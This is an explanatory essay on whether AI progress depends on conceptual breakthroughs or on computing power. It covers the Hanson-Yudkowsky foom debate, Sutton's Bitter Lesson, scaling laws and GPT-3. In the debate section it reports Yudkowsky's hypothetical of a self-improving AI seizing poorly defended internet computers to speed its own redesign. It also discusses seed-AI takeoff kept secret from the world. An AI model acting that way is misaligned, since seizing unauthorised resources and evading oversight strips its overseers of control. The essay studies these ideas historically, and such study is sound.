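# Key insight or computing power: how AI was expected to arrive and how it has been built

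## Two accounts of where AI progress comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do tasks that people use their intelligence for, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or planning a route. Most AI programs so far have done only one such task. General AI would be a single system that could do nearly all the intellectual work people can do.

Researchers have long disagreed about what it would take to build advanced AI. Many early writers on the dangers of AI, including the American theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, expected it to come from a conceptual breakthrough, which a small group might make on ordinary computers. Since 2012, however, the largest advances have come from companies applying far more computing power and data to fairly general learning methods.

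### Learning, compute and FLOP

For much of the field's history, programmers built "expert systems", which encoded human knowledge in a form a computer could process. Machine learning, the modern approach, does without these direct instructions. Ben Buchanan describes it in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data."

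A learning algorithm is a procedure that changes a program in response to examples so that the program makes fewer mistakes. In today's leading systems, that program is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum on. The weights, also called parameters, hold what the network has learned. GPT-3, a text model that OpenAI released in 2020, has about 175 billion of them.

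Training sets the network's weights. The algorithm feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a text model the right answer is the word that comes next, so ordinary writing can serve as training data. Inference is the use of the trained network, for instance when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip. Both stages use compute, which means both computing power and the amount of calculation a system takes. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

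A small case shows how the counting goes, using the rules of thumb in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Take one layer in which 1,000 neurons feed 1,000 others. It has a million weights, and each weight costs one multiplication and one addition, so passing one example through the layer takes about 2 million FLOP. Training on that example takes about three times as much, since the algorithm must also work backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error. With a million examples, each shown ten times, the total is

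6 million × 10 million = 6 × 10¹³ FLOP.

The typical chip in AI papers of 2012 had a peak speed of about 1.6 trillion FLOP per second. At a realistic 40% of peak, it would take about a minute and a half to do this job. The typical chip of 2021, working at lower numerical precision, would take less than half a second.

Real systems are much larger. The same kind of count gives about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the original Transformer, the 2017 network design that most leading models are now based on. For iGPT-L, an image model from 2020, Epoch AI instead multiplied 2,500 chip-days by 30% of the chip's peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. This gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, over a thousand times more than the Transformer.

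### What was missing

Buchanan's sentence names three inputs: algorithms, computing power and data. The two accounts disagree about which of them was in short supply.

On the first account it was the algorithm. Nobody knew how to organise a program that thinks, and a computer without such a program gets no cleverer by getting faster. The human brain is the standing argument for this view. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, notes in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that it runs on 20 watts, and that a person may need only a handful of examples where a machine needs billions. Some method evidently gets general intelligence out of modest means, and whoever found it might not need a giant machine. (One can reply that evolution did a great deal of the brain's training in advance.)

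The record up to 2010 also seemed to favour the first account. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) sets out an argument popular among technological optimists, that hardware will soon exceed the brain's processing power, that cheap hardware will then lead to the software within about two decades, and that human-level AI will therefore probably arrive before 2060. Critics usually dispute the step from cheap hardware to software. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) gave them some support. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no comparable growth in machine intelligence. One explanation, he thought, was that AI depends on rare inventions, which ten thousand researchers do not make ten times faster than a thousand.

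On the second account, the ideas mostly existed already in rough, general form, and the field lacked the compute and data to apply them. A learning method with too little of both performs badly, and observers cannot tell it from a wrong idea. Sandberg's billionfold figure does not settle the matter, because it measures the world's hardware, not how much of it any one learning program received.

Few people hold either account in a pure form, and everyone agrees that AI needs both a program and a computer to run it. The main disagreement is over whether a good idea can replace compute. On the first account it can, so once someone has the idea, general AI will need little compute. On the second, a good idea makes compute useful, but general AI still needs a lot of it.

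### Sutton's essay

The best-known statement of the second account is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a blog post by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning. It looks back over seventy years of AI research and concludes that general methods that take advantage of computing power eventually outperform, by a large margin, methods that build in human knowledge.

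He gives four examples. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, along with programs learning to judge how good a position was by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, methods based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more calculation. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, later went further in the same direction. In computer vision, researchers first looked for edges or cylinders, or wrote their own descriptions of image features. Deep networks later used almost none of these methods and performed much better.

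Sutton's explanation is the falling cost of computation. Researchers plan as if their compute were fixed, which leaves adding human knowledge as the only way to do better. But a project lasts a few years, while the price of compute keeps falling for decades. If the price halved every two years (a round figure, for illustration), compute would become almost three times cheaper over a three-year project and about a thousand times cheaper over twenty years of research. So built-in knowledge always helps at first, and satisfies the researcher, but later it gets in the way. Two kinds of method, search and learning, seem to him to keep improving without limit as compute grows. Search tries many possibilities and keeps the best, while learning adjusts a program using data or experience.

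Sutton's essay makes a weaker claim than the slogan that grew out of it. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a work on efficient network design, describes "Scale Is All You Need" as a popular belief that spread after Sutton's post, whether through his fault or his readers', and concludes that scale is necessary but not sufficient. Sutton's text supports the weaker reading. Search and learning are themselves ideas that people had to come up with. His account of speech recognition requires both that compute became plentiful and that "a means was found to put it to good use". The vision networks he describes keep convolution, a design that applies the same small filter across the whole image, because people know that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. He also wants researchers to build in "meta-methods", which requires a certain kind of insight. He did not say which learning method would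 lead to general AI, or how much compute it would need. In September 2025 he and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed whether language models, the most heavily scaled systems, are a dead end.

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen returns to the chess example in *Reflections on "The Bitter Lesson"* (2021) and raises some reservations. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, examined some 200 million positions a second, but it also evaluated each position using about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert chess knowledge. One of them, about how much a rook is worth behind a pawn that may soon capture and clear the way, was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen therefore calls Deep Blue a hybrid. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess from the rules alone and fits Sutton's pattern, but Nielsen guesses that the same approach in 1997 would have lost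 badly to Deep Blue, though he admits he has no evidence for this.

This is a problem for the word "ultimately" in Sutton's thesis. It could mean five years or a hundred, and a researcher choosing a method for the next decade learns little from it. Nielsen also objects to the choice of examples. Nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators. In factoring large whole numbers, better mathematics has brought far more progress than faster chips. Standard deep learning is nearly hopeless on some physics problems until someone builds the known symmetries into the network. Nielsen says that excluding calculators and factoring because they are not AI makes the thesis depend on how AI is defined. His objection seems right as far as it goes. Sutton picked his four cases himself, and all of them are games or perception, so they establish a pattern worth taking seriously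 but not a law.

Brooks goes further and argues that AI has never stopped depending on human ingenuity. People design the network and the training regime, and they assemble and label the data, which he considers another way of building in human knowledge. He is right, but this weakens the second account less than he supposes, because the general designs are the ones that went on to use more compute. His complaint about money has held up better. By 2019, many networks already needed more compute than individuals or even large university departments could afford. Sutton's explanation rests on the falling price of compute, which was only part of what happened. A 2026 rereading on Econlib, an economics website, credits much of the pace of progress to the amount of capital that investors put in.

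The disagreement between the two accounts is not settled. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and 2026 onward as another age of research, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He expects that a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform what AI can do.

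### What each account implies

The two accounts lead to different expectations on five practical matters, and the cases that follow test them.

The first is who can build general AI. If an idea is missing, any capable group with ordinary equipment could build it, and nobody can list the candidates in advance. If compute is missing, only those who can pay for it are candidates. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by over 100 independent experts, and the main training stage alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Followers may have an easier task than leaders because they can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation costs little, but somebody must already have built the stronger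 model.

On the first account, a small group with a few computers is easy to hide, but its whole advantage fits in a few pages, which one departing member could take away. On the second account, a project can hardly hide its chip purchases or data centres, though it can hide what it does inside them. Its method is worth less to a thief, who would still need the chips to use it. But the finished weights are a file, and a thief who copies them avoids the cost of training. The belief that scaling works can also be a kind of secret. The essayist Gwern Branwen, whom Nielsen quotes, described OpenAI as a company betting that it knew this when others did not, although Sutton had published much the same idea on the open web.

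The two accounts also differ on how suddenly general AI would arrive. A key insight could produce it without warning after years of disappointment. Outsiders can see roughly what is coming when progress depends on computing power, because larger training runs cost more and take time to prepare, and because researchers have fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute. Progress could still be sudden, since a particular skill can appear abruptly while error falls smoothly, and AI systems might begin to speed up AI research themselves.

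The two accounts differ most sharply over idle hardware, for a reason Sandberg worked out. If computers become fast enough to run a human-level program twenty years before anyone has the idea for it, and compute per dollar doubles every two years, a project that could have run one copy at the start can run about a thousand when the idea arrives. Sandberg and Shulman call this stock of idle machines a hardware overhang, and it makes a rapid and sharp jump possible. If hardware is the limit, the first such system will take nearly all the compute its makers can afford, leaving little for extra copies, and growth must wait for more chips. Even then, a finished training run frees a good deal of hardware at once, because training takes far more compute than a single use. In the small example above, training took 6 × 10¹³ FLOP and a single use takes 2 × 10⁶, so the chips that trained the layer could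 afterwards run it 30 million times in the time training took.

What a government could control depends on which account is right. It has few tools against an idea. Sandberg mentions incentives to limit the spread of dangerous work, and perhaps deliberately slowing chip progress, but doubts that anyone would adopt such measures against a breakthrough that most people did not expect. Chips and data centres are physical, expensive and countable, so if the second account is right, officials have something to license, tax or refuse to export. CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* complains that data and algorithms were getting most of the attention. Buchanan, who went on to advise the Biden White House, told the interviewer Jordan Schneider in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that the centrality of computing power was a hypothesis he could not prove in 2021 but has since seen come true.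 Control through computing power may be weakening, however. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distillation and methods for spreading one training run over several sites have reduced many projects' dependence on large central facilities.

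## The 2008 debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. They argued about whether a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, which they called "foom". According to the online forum LessWrong, they also held a live debate in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky's institute collected the posts, a transcript of the live debate and some later papers in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book of more than 700 pages. The debate was mainly about how fast AI would improve and how many groups would share in the gains, but both men's answers depended on what they thought AI progress consists of.

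By Hanson's summary, he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, either because programmers write it directly or because they copy human brains (p. 25). They disagreed mainly about the chance that one hand-written program would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10% (p. 26).

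### The plan to build a seed AI

Yudkowsky had hoped for years to build such a program. In an early mailing-list post, he defined a "seed AI" as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it, including its basic design. It makes itself more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and repeats this until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or is clever enough to invent nanotechnology. According to LessWrong's *Seed AI*, the first version would probably have very little intelligence, so success would depend on choosing the right starting conditions. A small group could hope to succeed because it would have to write only the seed, which would then improve itself.

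In his early papers, Yudkowsky treated this as a practical project. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he set out the steps from the world of that year to a smarter-than-human intelligence, and assumed that a seed AI would be the means. In May 2000 he announced a long document on how to build one, in a message headed *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), published by the Singularity Institute, explained how to make such a machine benevolent. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he divided the mind into five layers: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

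The institute shared the aim, and in 2006 it asked for money on its website to create a self-improving AI. A wiki history on the Alignment Forum lists it among the organisations that pursued a seed AI, alongside OpenCog and Adaptive AI. Its emphasis later moved to the danger of such an AI. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues give the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion". They take the term from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described machines that design ever smarter machines. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky joked that a better name would have been the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions" (p. 435). The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

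### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky started from the claim that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, the basic design of a mind, and that architecture depends mostly on deep insights (p. 406). His example of such an insight was the Bayes net, a mathematical way of representing what causes what. At Jane Street he guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights of that size, certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred (p. 445). He based the number on a comparison of what cognitive science textbooks already explained with what they left open, and he admitted that it was one of his more intuitive claims.

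Yudkowsky also argued from biology. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and he took at least 90% of that to be junk (p. 444). That leaves at most 75 megabytes to specify the whole body, including the brain. Because natural selection, a slow and simple process, had found this design, he concluded that it could not contain thousands of separate deep ideas.

Yudkowsky gave hardware a much smaller role. He had once extrapolated Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, to estimate when machines would match the brain, but had come to think this was silly (p. 19). In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had calculated that the supercomputers of 2008 would have the computing power of a human brain. In a comment under one of Hanson's posts, Yudkowsky wrote that Moravec had been about right on the hardware but had probably overstated how much computing power a mind needs.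 He suspected that one could build a roughly human-level mind on an ordinary desktop computer of 2008, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996" (pp. 256–257).

One of his reasons was that evolution had not designed the brain very cleverly. Another was that neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, while a 2008 processor took two billion steps a second, twenty million times as many. He thought that much of the brain's parallelism only makes up for this slowness (p. 266). He called the desktop figure a very rough estimate with no real numbers behind it, so it reflects his leaning more than a calculation.

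Yudkowsky's view of neural networks followed from this. When someone asked whether he used them, he answered "I think emphatically not" (p. 344). He listed five ways people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. The first was to raise enough venture capital for a supercomputer as fast as the brain and run the best available neural networks on it (p. 346). He compared such plans to hitting the problem with a really big rock. He also objected on safety grounds that builders who do not know how their AI works cannot predict that it will behave well (p. 345). He granted that two of the other plans, copying a brain and simulating evolution, would work eventually with enough resources (p. 347). The first plan on his list is fairly close to what the leading companies later did.

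Yudkowsky attributed the speed to recursive self-improvement, which he compared to interest on a bond (p. 259). If a £100 bond pays 10% a year (a made-up rate), an owner who spends the interest each year receives £500 over fifty years, while an owner who reinvests it earns over £11,600. Human researchers improve technology with brains that stay the same, whereas each improvement an AI made to itself would help it make the next. He thought this feedback loop would either die out quickly or explode, since steady growth would require the returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

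Yudkowsky thought computing power could still set off an intelligence explosion. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned changes, and so takes over poorly defended computers on the internet (p. 261). Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times faster (p. 263), the changes would take five years, and each later improvement would also benefit from the extra computing power.

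Yudkowsky argued separately that the gains would stay in one place, since his earlier points did not establish this (pp. 278–281). Researchers in 2008 were building AI on many incompatible designs. If two programs of different design each learned what an apple is, neither could use the other's concept, because they would in effect have written their thoughts in different languages. No database of ready-made concepts existed for a new program to load. Programs also could not share improvements to their code, because a change that helped one would not work in another. An AI that improved itself would therefore keep the benefit, and its competitors could not keep up by trading with it.

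Yudkowsky expected the takeoff to begin with a small team like those already trying to build general AI, a scenario he called "a brain in a box in a basement" (p. 436). The team would find some new deep insights, combine them with published ones, and keep working until it had an AI able to reprogram itself. Hanson objected that if the takeoff lasted two years and outsiders noticed after one, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was hardly unheard of (p. 408).

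Yudkowsky described an outcome that would count against his view. Programmers with only partial insight might build a mind that did many tasks well but could not improve itself, perhaps one that already used huge amounts of hardware, and through their own efforts raise it smoothly to average human ability (pp. 274–275). He thought this less likely but could not rule it out. This outcome describes the large language models of the following fifteen years better than his scenario of an AI built in a basement does.

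The weakest part of Yudkowsky's argument was the step from a feedback loop to an explosion. Hanson pointed out that anyone can produce a model in which growth runs to infinity by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else (pp. 354–355). *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a later critical post, similarly argues that in the early and mid-2000s, people who expected a fast takeoff had not yet answered many of the possible arguments for a slow one. It says very high confidence in a fast takeoff was therefore unreasonable at the time, whether or not one was coming.

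### Hanson's argument

Hanson started from the history of technology, with Douglas Engelbart as his test case. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team had shown the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group with the right insights could race ahead by improving its own tools, this one should have. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up (p. 10). Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have saved it, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which a large community of builders and users accumulates.

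Hanson found the same pattern on a larger scale. Farming and industry each raised the growth rate of the world economy a hundredfold or more, but the places that had them first gained only a modest lead, since others traded with them and copied them (pp. 439–440). Only the arrival of humans looked like a takeover, and early humans had few ways to share what they knew with their rivals. He attributed the difference to information leaks and shared standards, and he expected both in AI.

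He also disputed what makes a mind powerful, comparing its architecture to the street plan of a city (p. 446). Someone could lay out a better New York in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city's value lies mostly in the people and businesses already in it. Similarly, a mind needs a great deal of "content", meaning knowledge, routines and habits of attention, and he thought machines would have to inherit most of it from humans.

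Hanson also thought Yudkowsky's insights were too few. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would together multiply it by 2²⁰, or about a million, which Hanson thought nowhere near enough to overtake the world (p. 355). In the AI research he had read, he saw the same few designs repeatedly combined in new ways rather than a dense run of breakthroughs.

Hanson wrote less about hardware, but after the 2011 debate he made the remark that has held up best: "AI successes come when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously" (p. 497). This is close to Sutton's later thesis, although he drew it partly from older AI researchers, who had told him that most new designs rearrange old ones. But Hanson also admired Cyc, a project to type human knowledge into a computer by hand, and called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data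 into the right mathematical design (p. 341). He was right that content and hardware matter, but he did not foresee that a general learning method would learn the content by itself.

### Brain emulation, a route without the insight

Hanson thought that whole-brain emulation was more likely to come first than hand-written AI or machine learning, and guessed that it was two to six decades away (p. 26). An emulation is a copy of a particular human brain, made by scanning the brain in fine detail and running the result as software. Engineers would need good scanners, accurate models of brain cells and very large computers, but they would not need to know why the arrangement of cells produces thought. Yudkowsky disliked this approach, and said that it is hard to build a flying machine knowing only that birds somehow fly (p. 345).

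Carl Shulman, whose work on idle hardware with Anders Sandberg came two years later, contributed two guest posts on emulations. One was titled "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", a hard takeoff being another name for a foom. If the scans and models were ready and the computers were large enough, emulations might multiply quickly without anyone having solved the problem of intelligence. The idea of a sudden takeoff therefore did not depend on a key insight. Nor did all early writers on advanced AI expect it to come from a brilliant team in a basement. Hanson expected an economy of copied minds, and Moravec had been counting calculations per second since the 1980s.

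### The 2023 scoring

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the pseudonymous LessWrong author 1a3orn went through the book looking for predictions that events had since tested. 1a3orn judged each one by whether someone who had believed Hanson would have been more surprised by what happened than someone who had believed Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky won the argument about Cyc, a database of hand-written statements. Hanson had expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge (p. 226), while Yudkowsky had proposed replacing all the English names in the database with random symbols to see what the program could still do (p. 228). A chess program would play as well as before, but he thought Cyc would be left with little beyond some logic and counting. By 2023 Cyc held some 25 million statements and still had paying customers, but learned models had overtaken it on almost every task and did not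 need its contents. Hanson had conceded in 2011 that the project might have too little content or the wrong kind (p. 497).

Yudkowsky also did better in expecting AI to arrive before brain emulations, which looked as distant in 2023 as they had in 2008. 1a3orn gave this little weight, because both men had said they were very uncertain about dates and Hanson had only leaned towards emulations coming first.

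1a3orn judged that Hanson did better on both predictions about sharing between systems. Hanson had said that new technologies start in a confusing variety of forms and then settle on a standard one (pp. 339–340). AI did much the same, settling first on neural networks and then on the Transformer. Researchers now reuse one network's internal representations in another, and can merge two image generators that share a common origin by averaging their weights. Improvements also spread, since a better Transformer helps with speech, images and text. Yudkowsky had assumed in his forecast that the field would stay as divided as it was in 2008 (p. 281), but it did not.

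Several commenters on the post disputed this, noting that averaging works only between networks that began training from the same starting point, which rules out most pairs of large language models. One commenter would have given Yudkowsky the point about content, because companies mostly train each new system from scratch and discard the old one. Others answered that hobbyists were already using GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, to write training examples for smaller models, which is a form of distillation.

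Yudkowsky was largely right that one AI cannot simply transfer its thoughts to another, and his claim about code concerned an AI's edits to itself, not papers that people publish. But his prediction mattered because these limits on sharing were supposed to keep the gains inside one project. Hanson's forecast is better on that point, since methods spread between projects through publications, shared designs and copied outputs.

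Hanson also won on computing power, which 1a3orn considered a little more important than Cyc. Modern deep learning took off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose makers ran fairly old methods on graphics chips. The compute behind the largest projects then doubled about every six months until 2020, which would have greatly surprised anyone who had trusted Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had hedged a little, though, writing that he expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms" but could not rule out a large agency with huge amounts of hardware (p. 628).

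The objections on this point were more substantial. One commenter thought that if the main machine-learning papers of the 2010s had been sent back to 2008 without the chips, people would have got pretty far on the hardware of the time. Another noted that a finished language model can run on a laptop, so thinking takes little computing power and only finding the right program takes a lot. Yudkowsky's desktop estimate was for running a mind, not training one. In reply, someone pointed out that the models that fit on a laptop were much worse than the best ones and could not go on learning. A small model on a 2023 laptop was still a long way from a human-level mind on a 2008 desktop. The estimate therefore remains untested, but the computing power needed to find the program has turned out to be the larger obstacle, and his argument that AI could be built in a basement did not account for it.

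1a3orn left two questions undecided. One was whether human knowledge matters much compared with the right architecture. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as strong support for his view. Hanson replied that it was only weak evidence, since he had always allowed that narrow tools could work without much knowledge. Language models learn from much of what people have written, so one commenter judged that Hanson was right on this question. But they learn from raw text, and critics of the scoring also quote Hanson's prediction that AI would be able to use Cyc well before it could use ordinary human writing, when in fact it learned to use ordinary writing first.

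The other open question was whether progress would come from a few large insights or many small ones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, which sounds like Hanson's view. Some commenters answered that the idea behind the Transformer was simple and that GPT-4 was mainly a larger model. If they are right, this doesn't support either man very well, since neither predicted that progress would come from a few simple ideas and a great deal of computing power.

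1a3orn judged that Hanson had done a little better overall, but acknowledged that other weightings could give anything from a tie to a clear win. The sample is small, and one reader chose it from 700 pages of loosely worded argument. A reviewer of the post remarked that a prediction may have been astrology all along if people still dispute how it turned out. This seems fair for the two undecided questions, but less so for Cyc or the growth in computing power, where few people dispute the facts.

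### Yudkowsky's later account

Yudkowsky does not accept that he lost. In a later written discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which 1a3orn quotes, he said that GPT-3 had a simpler design and generalised more widely than he had claimed in the debate with Hanson. He was conceding that deep learning had gone further than he expected, but he presented this as a win because he thought Hanson had been further from the truth. Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for many specific domains. 1a3orn searched the book for the argument Yudkowsky remembered making, about general-purpose brain areas that let people design cars, and could not find it. The closest passage is a prediction that an AI able to do biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs (p. 277), which is about breadth and not simple design.

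He also accepted that many of the interesting recent results had come from "people spending huge compute", which had been much less true in 2008. He attributed this to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science". On this view, a mind could still run on a modest machine, and people use enormous ones because they do not know how to do without them. The human brain is some evidence for this, as is any later method that reaches the same result with less calculation. But the claim is hard to test. If every large training run counts as evidence of what researchers do not understand, only a general AI that runs on little computing power could settle the question, and nobody has built one.

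1a3orn thought that Yudkowsky had at least partly changed his mind, because he had since called for international law against very large clusters of chips. Someone who still believed that algorithms were the key would expect such a ban to push researchers towards better algorithms. But one can consistently hold that belief and support the ban if today's researchers need the clusters and cleverer ones would not. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if AI came soon, it was reasonable to guess that it would come from heavy use of computing power, as the recent results had.

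## From AlexNet to GPT-4: what larger training runs achieved

The growth in computing power that Yudkowsky had not expected began in 2012 at the University of Toronto, where the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton worked with two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes a network, which became known as AlexNet, that sorts photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. It had 60 million weights and learned from 1.3 million labelled photographs. On new photographs, its five best guesses included the right label more than four-fifths of the time, considerably more often than those of any earlier program.

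Little of AlexNet's method was new. Convolution and backpropagation, the backward step in training, both dated from the 1980s. AlexNet added a simpler rule for how neurons respond, which sped up training, and a way of switching neurons off at random so that the network did not just memorise its examples. The bigger change was in the available data and hardware. Other researchers had assembled ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, and video games had created a market for cheap chips that do many small calculations at once. Two of these graphics cards trained AlexNet in five to six days. Assuming each ran at 30% of its peak speed of 1.6 trillion FLOP per second, training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

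### The transformer

Language was harder to speed up in this way. The leading translation programs were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each step needed the result of the one before, so extra chips did little to shorten the work on a long sentence. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed dropping the step-by-step reading and relying on attention, a mechanism that earlier systems had nearly always combined with recurrence.

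Attention lets every token draw on every other token directly. The network computes three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query with the key of each token in the sentence, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. It divides the scores by the square root of the list's length, so that they do not grow too large, and turns them into weights that sum to one. The updated token is the weighted average of the values:

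Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Softmax turns the scores into weights by raising the constant e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If a sentence has three tokens and the scores are 2, 0 and 0, the first token gets 79% of the weight and the others just under 11% each. The calculation for one token doesn't depend on finishing the calculation for another, so a graphics chip can work on the whole sentence at once.

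Vaswani and colleagues trained their largest model in three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics chips. They estimated from chip time that training took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP; counting the arithmetic operations gives the 7 × 10¹⁸ mentioned earlier, about a third as much. On a standard English-to-German test, the model scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier system, which combined several networks, scored 26.4. On English to French, the model slightly beat a combination of networks that had taken about fifty times as much compute to train.

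The transformer was a good idea that replaced compute, as the first account allows. It also made compute more useful, since its advantage over recurrent networks grows with the size of the training run, according to Epoch AI. Other groups adopted it within a year. *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that virtually all systems in the main 2018 translation contest for news text used it.

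### GPT-2, scaling laws and GPT-3

OpenAI applied the transformer to a simpler task than translation, predicting the next token of ordinary web text. GPT-2, which OpenAI described in 2019, had 1.5 billion weights and learned from 40 gigabytes of text. It could answer some questions without having been trained to do so. It got 4% right on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and scored more than 35 points below the best specialised systems on a test of questions about a conversation.

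OpenAI then measured what a larger run would buy. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. They tracked the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts. If the model gave the actual next token a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p, and the loss of a model is the average over many tokens. For well-balanced runs, the loss L fell with training compute C in a regular way:

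L = (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.05

Because the exponent is small, ten times more compute cuts the loss by only 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). The formula gives a loss of 1.98 for a run a tenth the size of the one that later produced GPT-3, and 1.76 for the full run. That raises the probability the model typically assigns to the correct token from about 14% to about 17%. Halving the loss would take roughly a million (2²⁰) times the compute.

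Even that is optimistic. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so no model can bring the loss to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, therefore writes the law with a floor, as L = L∞ + A·C^−α, where L∞ is the loss that remains however much compute one adds. It treats such laws as local fits to data, not theorems, because the slope can change from one range of sizes to another.

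The same experiments bear on Yudkowsky's claim that architecture matters most. Kaplan and colleagues found that they could change the ratio of a network's width to its depth forty-fold with only a slight effect on the loss. The choice of a transformer did matter, though. A recurrent network, an older design, predicted the early tokens of a passage equally well but fell behind on later ones, where it had more text to retain.

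All ten people who signed that paper also signed the one on GPT-3 a few months later. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used the GPT-2 design with one change to the attention pattern, and made it over a hundred times larger, with 175 billion weights. Training covered 300 billion tokens. The rule for counting is the one from the small example earlier, six FLOP for each weight and each token, so the total is

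6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Training GPT-3 on the eight-chip machine that trained the transformer would have taken about 130 years. OpenAI instead used part of a large cluster that Microsoft supplied.

The team reduced 45 terabytes of web pages to 570 gigabytes of training text by filtering for quality and removing duplicates, then added books and Wikipedia. They also tried to delete passages that appear in the tests they planned to use, but a bug left some in, and a second training run would have cost too much. Instead, they measured the effect of the remaining passages and found it small on most tests.

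Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 by "few-shot" prompting, which means putting some worked examples before a question and letting the model continue the text, without changing its weights. GPT-3 scored 15% on Natural Questions without examples and 30% with them. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it reached 71%, beating systems that had special training and could also look up answers. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage. Critics had recently noted that doubling model size had gained only 1.5% on it, and concluded that using much more hardware and data was the wrong path. GPT-3 scored 76% without examples and 86% with them, against a previous best of 68%. It still did poorly on some tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

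*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that this ability to learn a task from a few examples was mostly absent in GPT-2. It came with the larger model and more text, without anyone adding a module for it.

### The Chinchilla correction

A larger model and more training text both require more compute, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between them. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times as many tokens. OpenAI followed that advice with GPT-3, and for two years most large models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of size.

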